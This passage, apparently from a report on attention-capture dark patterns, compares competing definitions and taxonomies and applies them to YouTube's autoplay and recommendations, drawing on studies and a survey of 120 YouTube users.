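Autoplay reduces the viewer's choice. Lukoff and colleagues describe a spectrum of consent. At one end, a viewer taps "play". Further along, she subscribes to a channel, agreeing in advance to see its videos. Autoplay is at the far end, where the app acts without her consent, and one respondent found it "weird for the app to start acting" before being told to. But the California wording requires a *substantial* effect and the EU wording a *material* one. A few seconds' notice and a Cancel button make the effect on any single decision look small. The effect on a whole evening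 may be larger, since a viewer can watch ten videos after choosing only the first.

A recognised dark pattern does not automatically fail an autonomy test. In *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) sort 59 known patterns under the three violations in Article 25 (deception, manipulation, and distortion or impairment). They also identify eight design factors that help determine when a pattern violates autonomy.

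*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns as designs that "covertly or overtly make people do things they would not otherwise do". Autoplay clearly meets this definition, and nobody has to prove deception or intent. But because the definition doesn't mention harm, it also covers most successful design, including a reminder to back up your files.

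**What is wrong with it, and for whom.** Mathur and colleagues concluded that no single definition could cover everything researchers call a dark pattern. The patterns resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing one feature. They describe patterns using six attributes:

- *Asymmetric* designs make one choice harder than another.
- *Restrictive* designs remove choices.
- Designs with *disparate treatment* put one group of users at a disadvantage.
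- *Covert* designs conceal how they influence people.
- *Deceptive* designs create false beliefs.
- *Information-hiding* designs obscure or delay what users need to know.

YouTube's autoplay is asymmetric, since continuing takes no effort and stopping takes a tap. It doesn't clearly have any of the other five attributes.

But asymmetry isn't necessarily wrong, so Mathur and colleagues ask the evaluator to say which value the design damages. If the value is individual welfare, a dark pattern changes people's choices in a way that benefits the designer and harms the user. Autoplay then counts whenever YouTube gains from extra viewing that leaves the viewer worse off. This definition gives a reason for using the 2023 criteria, because lost goals and regret are evidence of lost welfare.

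**What users expect.** *Beyond Dark Patterns* (Caragay, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on "concepts", the units of functionality that people learn to use across many apps, such as a shopping cart or a subscription. A design is dark if it meets two conditions: it departs from the concept the user expects, and the departure benefits the company to the user's detriment. A shop that adds an unrequested item to your cart meets both. Revealing the delivery charge only at the end is also unhelpful, but shoppers are used to it, so by this definition it isn't dark.

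Two shops in Caragay and colleagues' study show how much expectations can matter. Grove Collaborative, which sells household goods, put 13 suggested items in a new customer's cart. Some customers called the practice sneaky, even though Grove labelled the items clearly. Stitch Fix chose clothes for its customers and mailed them every month, and in about 200 reviews nobody accused its software of deceiving them. Caragay and colleagues attribute the difference to presentation, because Stitch Fix looks like a personal shopper, whereas Grove looks like an ordinary shop but adds items to the cart itself.

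YouTube provides a similar contrast. In 2010 it introduced Leanback, a separate mode that played an endless stream of recommendations for "effortless viewing". People who opened Leanback knew that videos would keep playing. When YouTube later added autoplay to its ordinary player, many viewers presumably expected a video to stop at the end, so the change could have met both conditions. Most viewers now expect the next video to start, so autoplay would no longer meet both conditions, even though it works in much the same way.

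Caragay and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives a "free pass" to designs that have become standard, and that the social media newsfeed may be inherently dark even though everyone is used to it. This weakness is serious for attention capture, because the features that take up the most time are also the most familiar. The test works better for designs that surprise users. If a viewer turns autoplay off on her phone and it still runs on her television, the app has departed from what she expected, probably against her interests.

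| Test | Does YouTube's autoplay count? |
|---|---|
| Manipulation against best interests (Lukoff and colleagues) | Only if open influence can be manipulation |
| Five criteria (Monge Roffarello and colleagues) | On some visits |
| Intent, deception and harm (the 2018 definition) | No, because it does not deceive |
| Effect on autonomy (California and EU wording) | Possibly, if the effect is large enough |
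| Any change in behaviour (*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*) | Yes, along with many harmless features |
| Loss of welfare (*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*) | When the viewer loses and YouTube gains |
| Departure from expectations (Caragay and colleagues) | Mostly no, now that viewers expect it |

The five criteria are the most useful of these for an auditor of video platforms. An auditor can apply them without finding a false statement or an admission of intent, and can reach different results for different visits. Some cases are still hard to judge with them.

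### Four hard cases

A thriller writer ends each chapter on a cliffhanger to exploit readers' curiosity. A reader who meant to stop at eleven loses track of time, is still reading at three, and regrets it at work the next day. A definition of attention-capture dark patterns should explain why the novel isn't one.

Even if the 2023 definition covers only digital interfaces, the same problem arises with a television series that has the same cliffhangers and reaches viewers through an app. An auditor who exempted novels on the grounds that absorption in them is meaningful, unlike absorption in a feed, would have to review the content, because some feeds are full of good things and some thrillers aren't.

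It is better to compare the same story with and without the design. A cliffhanger followed by a pause leaves viewers curious but still able to decide whether to continue. If the next episode starts automatically, the story is the same but viewers no longer have to make that decision. Any extra viewing is then due to autoplay, and the auditor can ask whether people regret that extra viewing. A novel has no equivalent feature, since the reader has to turn every page. A writer can make people lose as much sleep as a designer can, but the definition does not cover everything that keeps people awake.

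Suppose YouTube suggests a documentary that a viewer has never heard of. She abandons what she was doing, watches it to the end and is delighted. The app has still distracted her from her goal. If the suggestion also exploited a bias, it meets one criterion of each kind, the minimum suggested above.

The best reply is to ask the viewer whether she minds having dropped her original goal. People change their plans for good reasons, and a viewer who would endorse the change afterwards has replaced her goal rather than lost track of it. So the auditor needs her answer and can't infer harm just from her leaving the recipe.

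The auditor has to judge the whole visit, because the quality of each video doesn't settle whether a design counts. In the survey by Lukoff and colleagues, one person felt there was "no escape" from one interesting documentary after another, and another kept watching church videos at night. The same row of thumbnails can also be a welcome suggestion at six and what Monge Roffarello and colleagues call a "guilty pleasure" recommendation at midnight.

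Designers can cause harm without intending to. The people who built infinite scroll thought they were sparing users an interruption, and a company that automatically keeps whichever version of a page holds people longest may never have discussed the consequences. The 2023 definition refers to a pattern "that a designer uses to exploit" vulnerabilities, which sounds deliberate, but the same paper says that designers often try to improve a service without considering the harmful side effects.

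An auditor can conclude that a feature captures attention without accusing anyone of intending it, just as an inspector can judge a staircase dangerous from how people fall down it, whatever the builder knew. Motive matters when deciding on a penalty, and the auditor can leave it to whoever makes that decision. If the company keeps the feature after seeing the auditor's evidence, it can no longer say that it didn't know. Some people would still require intent because they worry that every popular product would otherwise become a suspect. That worry is reasonable, but the requirement for a mechanism already addresses most of it.

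**Regret without manipulation.** A man who chooses a three-hour film from a review, searches for it by name, watches it to the end and wishes he hadn't fully meets the regret criterion. The app would nearly qualify under an older definition from research on mobile apps, which includes designs that leave users "feeling like they've wasted their time". Under the 2023 criteria, this case doesn't count as a pattern because no feature exploited a bias or made a decision for him.

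A case is harder to judge if autoplay was running but made no difference. For example, a viewer determined to watch all ten episodes would have clicked on each one anyway. Autoplay was on and the viewer regrets watching, but autoplay did not cause the regret. Only a comparison with autoplay switched off could reveal this, so auditors who rely on surveys will sometimes blame the feature unfairly. An auditor with only survey evidence should write that viewers *associate* their regret with autoplay.

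### Judging YouTube's autoplay on three visits

Other dark patterns also have to be judged in context. Brignull gives the example of a pre-ticked box, which might be acceptable on an organ donation form but not when it adds a case to the basket of someone buying a tablet. He therefore named his pattern "sneak into basket" rather than "default settings". Autoplay should be judged in context too, so the table applies the five criteria to three ways an adult with autoplay on uses YouTube on her phone. The entries for the three effects are expectations for a typical viewer, and an auditor would have to check them with real viewers.

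| Criterion | Music while working | Looking up a recipe | Watching late at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a bias | Yes: inertia | Yes: inertia | Yes: inertia and immediate reward |
| Automates the experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loses track of goals | No: it helps her keep working | Yes, if the next video draws her in | Unclear: she may have had no definite goal |
| Loses sense of time and control | Unlikely | Sometimes | Likely |
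| Regrets the time spent | Unlikely | Likely, if dinner suffers | Likely the next morning |
| Does it count? | No | Yes, if she stays | Yes |

The two mechanisms hardly change between columns because the software is the same, so all the disagreement comes from the effects.

Background music is the easy case, and Monge Roffarello and colleagues use it as an example of useful autoplay. The listener wants music to keep playing while she works. If it stopped after every song, she would have to keep picking up her phone, which would distract her more than autoplay does. She may still lose track of time, but because she is absorbed in her work rather than because of autoplay.

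The viewer following the recipe has a definite purpose that ends when the video does, so autoplay is at best useless to her. While her hands are covered in flour, YouTube may replace the recipe she needs to check again with a video about knives. If she cancels it, the nuisance is too small to make autoplay a dark pattern. If she watches that video and then a restaurant tour, a feature that acted without her input has made her lose track of her goal, and the design counts as a dark pattern.

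Late-night viewing is a difficult case. At ten o'clock a viewer wants to unwind, and people in that mood told Lukoff and colleagues that they preferred to let YouTube take control. At one o'clock she is still watching, and in the morning she wishes she had gone to bed. A defender of autoplay could fairly say that she agreed to let the app choose the videos, but it doesn't follow that she agreed to a session with no end. Her consent at ten is much weaker evidence of what she wanted in the third hour than in the first. Autoplay counts as a dark pattern here, even without a lost goal, because two mechanisms and two effects are present. A version that stopped after an hour and asked whether to continue would respect what she wanted at ten and might spare her the regret.

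A design can meet the general definition without matching one of the named types, as YouTube's autoplay shows. The 2023 typology uses YouTube to illustrate a pattern called Neverending Autoplay, in which there is never a point at which the user can stop and reflect, and the option to turn autoplay off is "hidden or non-existent". Yet the same paper reports a seven-second countdown, says that YouTube users can "easily" switch autoplay off with a slider in the player, and later recommends that slider as a model for other designers.

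Read literally, the description excludes autoplay on YouTube's phone app. Monge Roffarello and colleagues do say that the types are only "ideal types" without strict rules for membership, and a switch is of little use to someone too absorbed to reach for it. These are reasons to revise the description, but they don't make the phone app's autoplay fit the current one. An auditor would do better to record both that the feature meets the general definition on late-night visits and that on a phone it doesn't match Neverending Autoplay as the paper describes it. The name fits better on a television, because the viewer has to leave the video and look through Settings to find the switch.

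## Naming the pattern: the competing vocabularies

An auditor who decides that a feature captures attention must also choose what to call it. The name matters because it connects the feature to research on other designs with the same name. If YouTube's autoplay and Facebook's share a name, readers will assume that a study of one also applies to the other. Since 2010, researchers have published several sets of names that group the same features differently.

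### From shopping tricks to wasted time

Brignull started his gallery in 2010 to expose and shame companies. He sorted their designs into twelve types with memorable names, such as Roach Motel for a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. Only Disguised Ads directly concerned attention, although later researchers adapted Roach Motel and Friend Spam to attention as well. Brignull's site, now called Deceptive Patterns, also displays a December 2020 complaint that fits none of the twelve types closely. Its writer said that media players were losing their square stop button and suspected a tactic to keep viewers "captive".

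Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk published a list of malicious interface designs in the same year. According to Monge Roffarello and colleagues, it covered distractions such as eye-catching videos and animations in advertisements. The early lists had a term for interruptions, such as an advertisement flashing beside a recipe, but none for designs that prolong viewing, such as autoplay that keeps a cook watching for two hours after the recipe has ended.

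Game researchers supplied the first names for designs that waste time. In 2013 José Zagal and colleagues described seven dark patterns in games, two of which they called "temporal". One was Grinding, as when players of *World of Warcraft* repeatedly kill monsters to earn experience points. The other was Playing by Appointment, as when a crop in *FarmVille* loses its value if the player doesn't return in time to harvest it. Neither name suits a video platform very well, since someone who stays off YouTube for a week usually loses nothing.

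Lukoff and colleagues called for a common language of attention-capture dark patterns in 2021, partly because designs like YouTube's had no agreed names. Monge Roffarello and De Russis made a first attempt in *Towards Understanding the Dark Patterns That Steal Our Attention* (2022). They monitored their own use of Facebook and YouTube for a week and identified five patterns: Recommendations, Autoplay, Pull-to-refresh, Infinite scrolling and Social Investment. Social Investment refers to likes, comments and follower counts, which give people something to lose by leaving. A week of self-observation by two researchers is a small basis for a vocabulary, but they checked phones and computers separately and found pull-to-refresh only in the phone apps.

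### Names from streaming services

Akash Chaudhary and colleagues' *Are You Still Watching?* (2022) examined dark patterns and unintended viewing behaviour on video streaming platforms, so its names for them come from video rather than shopping or games. "Feature fog" means making it harder for viewers to track how long they have been watching. The paper's example was Netflix's player, which did not show the time elapsed since the start of a video. "Bias grind" means overloading viewers with content that matches their interests, through an endless scroll of recommendations based on their viewing history.

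The study found that recommendations can increase the chances of regret by 34 per cent. Monge Roffarello and colleagues repeat this figure without a baseline, so the size of the effect is unclear. Suppose viewers regret half of their sessions when they don't follow recommendations. A 34 per cent rise in probability would mean they regret 67 per cent of sessions when they do. A rise of 34 percentage points would make that 84 per cent. If "chances" means odds, which would rise from 1 to 1.34, it would be 57 per cent.

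The 34 per cent figure doesn't show on its own that recommendations caused the regret. People who are already bored or tired may rely more on recommendations and also be more likely to regret the evening. An auditor can cite the study as evidence that recommendations and regret are correlated on streaming services, but should leave out the figure unless they also give the baseline.

### How the 2023 typology was made

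Monge Roffarello and colleagues built their typology from other people's research. They ran eleven searches of the Association for Computing Machinery's guide to the computing literature, which also covers other publishers, for research articles published since 2000 and found 1,334 records. They removed 414 duplicates and rejected 822 papers based on their titles and abstracts. They read the remaining 98 in full and rejected 55, which left 43.

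To be included, a paper had to discuss both manipulative design and overuse, and connect them through particular features of a service. The researchers excluded papers that studied problematic internet use without linking it to an interface, and papers that tested remedies such as timers without analysing the designs that made them necessary.

These rules make sense for collecting names, but they admitted only papers that had already connected a design with overuse. An auditor can therefore learn from the review which designs researchers blame, but not how often the same designs are harmless. A study that found autoplay did not lead to overuse might never have come up in a search for "dark patterns" or "smartphone overuse".

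One researcher drafted a data-extraction form and tested it on ten papers, and the other two made small changes. After using the form on all 43 papers, the researchers went through the collection again to find examples of patterns. They kept some existing names, broadened others and invented the rest. For instance, they renamed Chaudhary's "feature fog" Time Fog to make clear that the missing feature is information about time.

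| Type | Papers | What the user encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite Scroll | 16 | More items load as she moves down the page |
| Neverending Autoplay | 14 | New videos keep starting without any action from her |
| Disguised Ads and Recommendations | 14 | Advertisements and suggested posts look like posts from people she follows |
| Guilty Pleasure Recommendations | 12 | Personalised suggestions appeal to her weaknesses |
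| Fake Social Notifications | 9 | Messages falsely appear to come from a friend, or alerts report activity she has no connection with |
| Recapture Notifications | 7 | Alerts try to bring her back after she has left |
| Grinding | 7 | She has to repeat a task to unlock a reward |
| Casino Pull-to-refresh | 6 | Pulling down on the screen may or may not reveal something new |
| Attentional Roach Motel | 6 | Signing up is easy, but logging out or deleting the account is hard |
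| Playing by Appointment | 5 | She has to return at set times or lose something |
| Time Fog | 1 | The service hides how much time has passed |

### The types that matter most for video

**Neverending Autoplay** covers two different features. On Facebook and Instagram, a video in the feed starts when it appears on the screen. On YouTube, the next video starts when the last one ends. Monge Roffarello and colleagues suggest that social networks use autoplay to get people to interact with more items, while YouTube's version makes viewing sessions longer. Of the 14 papers they cite for the pattern, they place five in social networks and six in video streaming, so fewer than half clearly concern autoplay of the next video. (The total in their summary table is 5, apparently a misprint, since the text cites all 14.) In one of these studies, people described autoplay as more acceptable than designs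 that hide information, but also as one of the more influential designs.

**Infinite Scroll** is supported by the most papers, 16, but 14 of them concern social media, and nine of those discuss Facebook. The researchers suspect that endless pages cause the most trouble when the items are bite-sized. That would apply to YouTube Shorts, where each swipe brings up another video. It applies less clearly to YouTube's home page, where a viewer who scrolls past forty thumbnails is still choosing what to watch.

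**Guilty Pleasure Recommendations** is the hardest of these names to apply, because an auditor can't tell from a screenshot whether a suggestion will leave someone feeling guilty. Four of the twelve papers concern Facebook and three concern YouTube. The typology also describes these recommendations as hard to disable without outside tools such as the browser extension Unhook. That is now only partly true on YouTube, where users can clear the home page by deleting their watch history and turning it off.

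Chaudhary's study is the only basis for **Time Fog**. An auditor who uses the name should record which information is missing. A player that doesn't show the time elapsed may still show the time remaining, and neither figure shows how long a viewer has spent on five videos in a row. Monge Roffarello and colleagues add that mobile games often hide the phone's clock by filling the screen. Full-screen video can also hide it, although most people who watch a film in full screen want a bigger picture and don't mind losing the clock.

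**Recapture Notifications** bring people back to a service, whereas autoplay prolongs the current visit. Two of the seven papers concern video platforms. In the survey by Lukoff and colleagues, one YouTube user complained that notifications "create my schedule for 20-30 minutes". An auditor who measures only the length of each visit will miss this effect, because ten short visits can take as much time as one long one.

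**Casino Pull-to-refresh** also exists on YouTube, where pulling down on the phone app's home screen loads new recommendations. But five of the six papers are about social networks, and the word "casino" compares the gesture to a slot machine, a comparison an auditor should avoid without separate evidence.

The other five types matter less for deciding about autoplay or recommendations, though some video platforms use them. An Attentional Roach Motel concerns leaving the service altogether. Its best-documented example is Facebook, which moved its logout button into a menu in 2010. Disguised Ads and Recommendations may apply when a suggested video looks like one from a channel the viewer follows.

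The number of papers behind a type measures how much attention researchers have given it, not how common or harmful the design is. Sixteen papers on Infinite Scroll and one on Time Fog may mean only that many researchers study Facebook and few study Netflix. The papers also aren't independent. The 14 on autoplay include *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, which reviewed existing definitions, and two papers led by Lukoff, who also co-wrote the typology. One good experiment on autoplay would be more useful to an auditor than several papers that mention it in a list.

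### Do the old names work on new services?

Mildner, Savino and colleagues (2023), in *About Engaging and Governing Strategies*, tested the older vocabularies on social media. Six researchers each recorded themselves using two of four apps (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter) to do tasks such as posting something and deleting an account. Two of the study's authors then checked more than 16 hours of recordings against a list of 80 dark patterns from eight earlier taxonomies.

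Of the 80 patterns, 44 appeared on at least one of the four apps, and 32 appeared on all four. The remaining 36 appeared on none, including all seven of Zagal's game patterns. Names that came from studying many kinds of interface fit best. Some of the narrower ones could hardly have fit, such as Captive Audience, which requires a person to enter a particular physical space.

The researchers also created 22 new codes for designs that the old names didn't cover. They grouped autoplay, infinite scrolling and pull-to-refresh under "interactive hooks", meaning reward schemes that keep people entertained and make them stay longer. Interactive hooks are one of two "engaging strategies", along with "social brokering", which pushes people to make more connections. Designs that steer people's decisions within the service, such as confusing menus, are "governing strategies".

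*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to merge the vocabularies. It combines ten academic and regulatory taxonomies into an ontology, an organised set of categories with agreed definitions, which has 64 types on three levels. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025) explains that only the low-level types depend on a particular context or technology. When a new kind of app appears, a regulator can therefore keep the high and middle levels and add new low-level types.

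Attention Capture is a middle-level pattern in the ontology, under Forced Action, according to Dong and colleagues, who include Gray. By the same logic, autoplay is a low-level type of Attention Capture, since it is a specific feature. But Forced Action describes autoplay poorly when viewers can press a Cancel button to avoid the next video, and a company could fairly object to a report that listed its autoplay under that category. The auditor can avoid this objection by citing only the name "Attention Capture".

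### Names for strategies

*The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) starts with categories from earlier papers, including the 2023 typology, and adds designs that the researchers found on the platforms themselves. They recorded 583 instances of such designs on seventeen platforms. To do this, they created an account for an invented 17-year-old girl, connected through a European location, and recorded what each service showed her. They also stayed away from each platform for a week to see how it would try to bring her back.

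They sorted 63 designs into four strategies according to how each design keeps people on a service:

- *Pressuring* creates an obligation, such as LinkedIn's prompts to congratulate a contact.
- *Enticing* offers pleasure or arouses curiosity.
- *Trapping* makes it hard to stop or leave. Logging out of TikTok, for example, took five steps.
- *Lulling* makes continuing so easy that people do it without thinking.

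"Autoplay and Autoadvance" and "Endlessness and Visual Overwhelm" are both forms of lulling. Lulling made up 27.5 per cent of the 334 instances on apps and pressuring made up 34.4 per cent. These percentages don't measure time spent, and one autoplay setting may take up more of a teenager's evening than a dozen rating requests.

The four strategies help when a design matches none of the 2023 types. YouTube let people hide its Shorts section but restored it after 30 days, which Chen and colleagues classified as trapping. They also found all four strategies together on YouTube's main page, in features such as provocative thumbnails, notification badges and a small player that keeps running while the viewer browses. An auditor who gave the page only one label would miss most of the strategies.

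In *Unveiling the Expanding Landscape of Attention-Capture Damaging Patterns*, Gomes, Correia and colleagues (2025) propose three categories based partly on psychological effects: cognitive manipulation and interface ambiguity, compulsive engagement, and disruption of healthy use. They pair each pattern with an alternative, which makes the taxonomy convenient for designers, who need something to build instead. For videos that start automatically, the alternative is "Press-to-Play", a thumbnail that the viewer has to tap.

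The categories in *Attention-Capture Damaging Patterns in UI Design* (Gomes, Schneider and Correia, 2025) overlap too much for an auditor to rely on them. The paper places autoplay of shared Instagram videos under compulsive engagement, but YouTube's automatic countdown to the next video under disruption of healthy use. The countdown could reasonably belong in either category, since it can both prolong a session and disrupt someone's sleep. Gomes and colleagues describe the taxonomy as work in progress and have not yet tested it with users.

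### One feature, several names

| Vocabulary | Autoplay | Infinite scroll | Endless recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, 2022 | Autoplay, as a potentially "habit-forming" design | Part of bias grind | Bias grind |
| Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2022 | Autoplay | Infinite scrolling | Recommendations |
| Monge Roffarello and colleagues, 2023 | Neverending Autoplay | Infinite Scroll | Guilty Pleasure Recommendations |
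| Mildner and colleagues, 2023 | Auto playing, an interactive hook | Infinite scrolling, an interactive hook | Social brokering, when the suggestions are people |
| Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Attention Capture (nearest middle-level category) | Attention Capture (nearest middle-level category) | Attention Capture (nearest middle-level category) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Autoplay and Autoadvance (lulling) | Endlessness and Visual Overwhelm (lulling) | Tailoring Content to Base and Hyper-Personalized Pleasures (enticing) |
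| Gomes and colleagues, 2025 | Autoplay of Shared Reels (compulsive engagement); video countdowns (disruption of healthy use) | Infinite Comments Scroll (compulsive engagement) | No entry in the preview of the taxonomy |

Similar names in the same row of a report can also describe different patterns. Time Fog hides how long someone has been watching, while Chen and colleagues use "Navigational Fog" for confusing menus, which are closer to an Attentional Roach Motel. "Bias grind" concerns recommendations and has little to do with Grinding in games. Anyone who counts search results for "fog" or "grind" will therefore be counting different patterns together.

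None of these vocabularies has a separate name for the full-screen short-video feed, even though it may be the most absorbing design of all. An auditor of TikTok therefore has to use several names and should explain that the features work together. Counting them as three separate patterns could make TikTok look three times as bad as a service with only one, and there is no evidence for scoring services that way.

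### Everyday or technical words

Monge Roffarello and colleagues chose everyday language for their pattern names, following the architect Christopher Alexander, who wanted the names of design patterns to be "alive" and to inspire people. They point out that Brignull could have called Sneak into Basket something like "opt-out e-commerce", but doubt that this name would have reached as many people. Gray (2026) also draws on Alexander's idea of a pattern language in *The Dark Patterns Knowledge Stack*, which proposes a new way to organise what researchers know about dark patterns.

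Vivid names can mislead people who haven't read the definitions. Mildner and colleagues give the example of Immortal Accounts, which sounds like accounts that nobody can delete but refers to services that require people to create an account. They also found two definitions of Privacy Zuckering, which is named after Mark Zuckerberg. All four apps used the pattern under Brignull's broad definition, but only two did under a narrower one.

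"Guilty Pleasure Recommendations" has a similar problem, because it implies that the viewer already feels guilty. Someone may enjoy celebrity gossip without guilt and still lose three hours to it. A plain name such as "personalised recommendations" is duller, but an auditor can use it before knowing how viewers feel. The vivid name suits a campaign or newspaper article better, once there is evidence to justify it.

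### How much context a name should include

Between 2022 and 2023, Autoplay became Neverending Autoplay, Recommendations became Guilty Pleasure Recommendations, and Pull-to-refresh became Casino Pull-to-refresh. The longer names were meant to avoid condemning every use of a feature. "Neverending" doesn't quite do this for autoplay, because it also describes harmless uses. Someone who plays music while working, for example, may want it never to end. A company could also argue that the name doesn't apply to YouTube's autoplay, which eventually stops when the viewer is inactive.

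Brignull's name "Sneak into Basket" includes the situation in which the pattern occurs. The equivalent for video would be something like "autoplay after a completed task" or "autoplay late at night". Unlike "neverending", these names distinguish the recipe and the late-night visit from the background music.

But names this specific would multiply quickly, and evidence filed under one would be hard to find by searching for another. The ontology's three levels offer a reasonable compromise. An auditor can put "Attention Capture" in the heading so others can find the case, then name the feature and describe the visit in a sentence: "next-video autoplay, on by default, after a viewer has finished the recipe she searched for."

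### Ideal types or strict rules

The 2023 researchers called their list a typology rather than a taxonomy because it has no strict rules for deciding which type a design belongs to. Its types are "ideal" in that they combine the features most cases share. Mildner and colleagues instead kept strictly to existing definitions so that their two coders would stay consistent with each other.

The difference shows up on Twitter. Monge Roffarello and colleagues give its verified badge as an example of Grinding, because people needed an active, notable account to get one. Mildner and colleagues found no Grinding when they examined Twitter. The strict definition is probably only part of the reason. Their reviewers used new accounts and spent an average of 41 minutes on each recording, which is hardly enough time to pursue a badge.

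Strict definitions also create gaps. "Confirmshaming" means using guilt to push people into a choice, so Mildner and colleagues couldn't apply it to messages that used praise for the same purpose. They had to create another code, "persuasive language". If auditors were equally strict about Neverending Autoplay, they would need another name for autoplay in apps with a visible off switch.

Loose definitions make it harder for two people to classify a design the same way. Chen and colleagues had two of their team separately apply the first version of their codebook to two platforms, and the pair's agreement score was below 0.6, the minimum the team had set. After discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions, the pair scored 0.715 on two other platforms. Both had helped write the codebook, so outsiders using it for the first time would probably agree less often. A high score also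 doesn't show that a design is harmful, since two people can agree on what counts as autoplay without knowing whether it harms anyone.

Caragay and colleagues suggest another way to make judgements consistent. Organisations could publish catalogues of how standard functions should work, and evaluators could compare apps against them. For autoplay, an entry might specify a countdown, a Cancel button and an off switch that works on every device. This would settle many arguments about whether an app departs from the standard, but somebody would still have to set the standard.

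Loosely defined types are good enough for finding designs that deserve a closer look. But the auditor needs written rules, and a second person to apply them independently, for a count that other people will compare over time or a decision that carries a penalty.

### "Dark", "deceptive", "damaging" or "addictive"

Researchers also disagree about what to call the whole category. The main objection to "dark patterns" is that it associates darkness with harm. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) notes that "dark" is also a common description of skin tone, and calls the word less accurate than "deceptive". Monge Roffarello and colleagues cite research on a "bad is black" effect, in which people imagine wrongdoers as having darker skin, and argue that the field should use more welcoming language. That research didn't test the term "dark patterns", but their argument doesn't depend on such a test.

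There are practical reasons to keep the term "dark patterns". It is broad enough to cover coercion and temptation as well as lies, and lawmakers have adopted it. ACM (2023), the Dutch consumer and competition authority, published a set of definitions that includes one from California's privacy law. Gray still used the term in 2026. Anyone who uses a new term therefore has to mention the old one so that readers can find the earlier research and the relevant law.

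Brignull chose "deceptive" when he renamed his site. The word suits most of his original twelve patterns, which trick people into believing something false. It suits attention capture much less well, because only four of the eleven types in the 2023 typology deceive anyone. The paper's title still contains "deceptive", the term first chosen for the typology and later rejected. If an auditor calls autoplay a "deceptive design", the company can correctly reply that the countdown is in plain view.

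As a replacement, the authors chose "damaging patterns", a term from a blog post by the researcher and artist Caroline Sinders, who credited an unnamed workshop participant. The term avoids the association with skin colour and can cover designs that don't deceive users. But using it implies that a design causes harm, which an auditor may not have concluded. It is odd to call autoplay a damaging pattern while accepting, as the authors do, that it suits background music.

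"Addictive" has the advantage that the public already uses it, and it directs attention to repeated use over months rather than to one bad evening. Many researchers have also framed the subject this way. Searches for terms such as "internet addiction" and "smartphone addiction" produced 691 results for the 2023 review, about half the total. According to that review, however, researchers dispute whether ordinary phone and computer use should be described as addiction at all. Dong and colleagues add that the components of addiction can be hard to separate.

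Calling autoplay "addictive" also sets the wrong standard of proof. The cook who lost two hours to videos isn't addicted, and she may not open the app again for a week. A company can defend autoplay by showing that few viewers meet any clinical definition of addiction, even though thousands of people like her still lose evenings to it.

Chen and colleagues' term, "engagement-prolonging design", is the most neutral of the alternatives. It describes what a feature does and leaves open whether people mind it, so it works well in a first description. It is too broad for a final judgement because it also covers designs that make people visit more often or reveal more about themselves, and some that they are glad to have. Once an auditor has evidence of unwanted viewing, "attention-capture dark pattern" describes the harm more precisely, and she can use it without having to prove deception or addiction.

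## Asking users where they lose control

The easiest way to find out whether a feature makes people spend more time than they intended is to ask them. Lukoff and colleagues did this for YouTube's phone app in 2021. Their survey covers the app as it was then, and respondents did not often mention YouTube Shorts.

### What 120 YouTube users answered

Lukoff and colleagues recruited 120 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the past week, a figure they looked up in the app instead of guessing. Half watched for more than 101 minutes a day.

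Each person had to name three things about the YouTube app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time on it, and three that made them feel least in control. The researchers wrote "things" because people who tested the survey weren't sure whether ads or recommendations counted as "mechanisms", and giving examples might have steered the answers.

This produced 720 answers. The researchers set aside 112 that had no real content and 141 about something other than the app's interface, such as battery life or the person's own willpower. The other 467 each named a design mechanism, a part of the interface such as search or autoplay. Nine mechanisms each came up at least 15 times.

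| Feature | Mentions | Share that meant less control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Ads | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play controls | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

These percentages are shares of mentions, not of users. The 87 per cent for autoplay represents about 28 answers, so at most about 28 of the 120 people blamed it. Everyone had to list three complaints, even if they were happy with the app. The survey therefore shows which features come to mind when people think about losing control, but not how many people lose it.

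The most surprising result is that nobody complained about playlists, even though YouTube plays their videos one after another without a tap, much as autoplay does. This is probably because the viewer chose the videos beforehand and the list ends. If so, people object to autoplay mainly because YouTube picks the next video and there is always another, and less because videos start by themselves.

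Ads drew the highest share of complaints, but they are a different problem because an unskippable ad takes away control only briefly and rarely keeps people watching for hours. A feature that makes users feel out of control is therefore not necessarily an attention-capture dark pattern.

*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of how many people want to change how they use YouTube. It surveyed 606 American users without advertising for people who wanted to cut down. About half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. The question was whether they were trying to "take more control", and that wording may have encouraged some to say yes. About a third of the goals people gave were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones. Shorter sessions would not help someone who wants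 to watch different things.

### Three complaints about recommendations

The figure of 77 per cent for recommendations combines three complaints that have little in common. Lukoff and colleagues coded them separately.

| What the answer was about | Mentions | Share that meant less control | Negative mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant recommendations | 42 | 100% | 42 |
| Relevant recommendations | 45 | 53% | about 24 |
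| Settings for recommendations | 41 | 81% | about 33 |
| Total | 128 | 77% | about 99 |

Only about 24 of the 99 negative mentions were complaints that the suggestions were too engaging. In these, people wrote about rabbit holes and wondered how they had ended up watching a video. Their answers are the most direct evidence for the claim that recommendations capture attention by tempting people.

The 42 complaints about irrelevant recommendations concern the opposite problem, suggestions that don't tempt people. One person kept seeing the same videos "over and over". Dull suggestions can waste time too, because people scroll past them looking for something better. A company could respond to the 77 per cent figure by making its suggestions more accurate, which would please the largest group of complainers but might make things worse for the 24.

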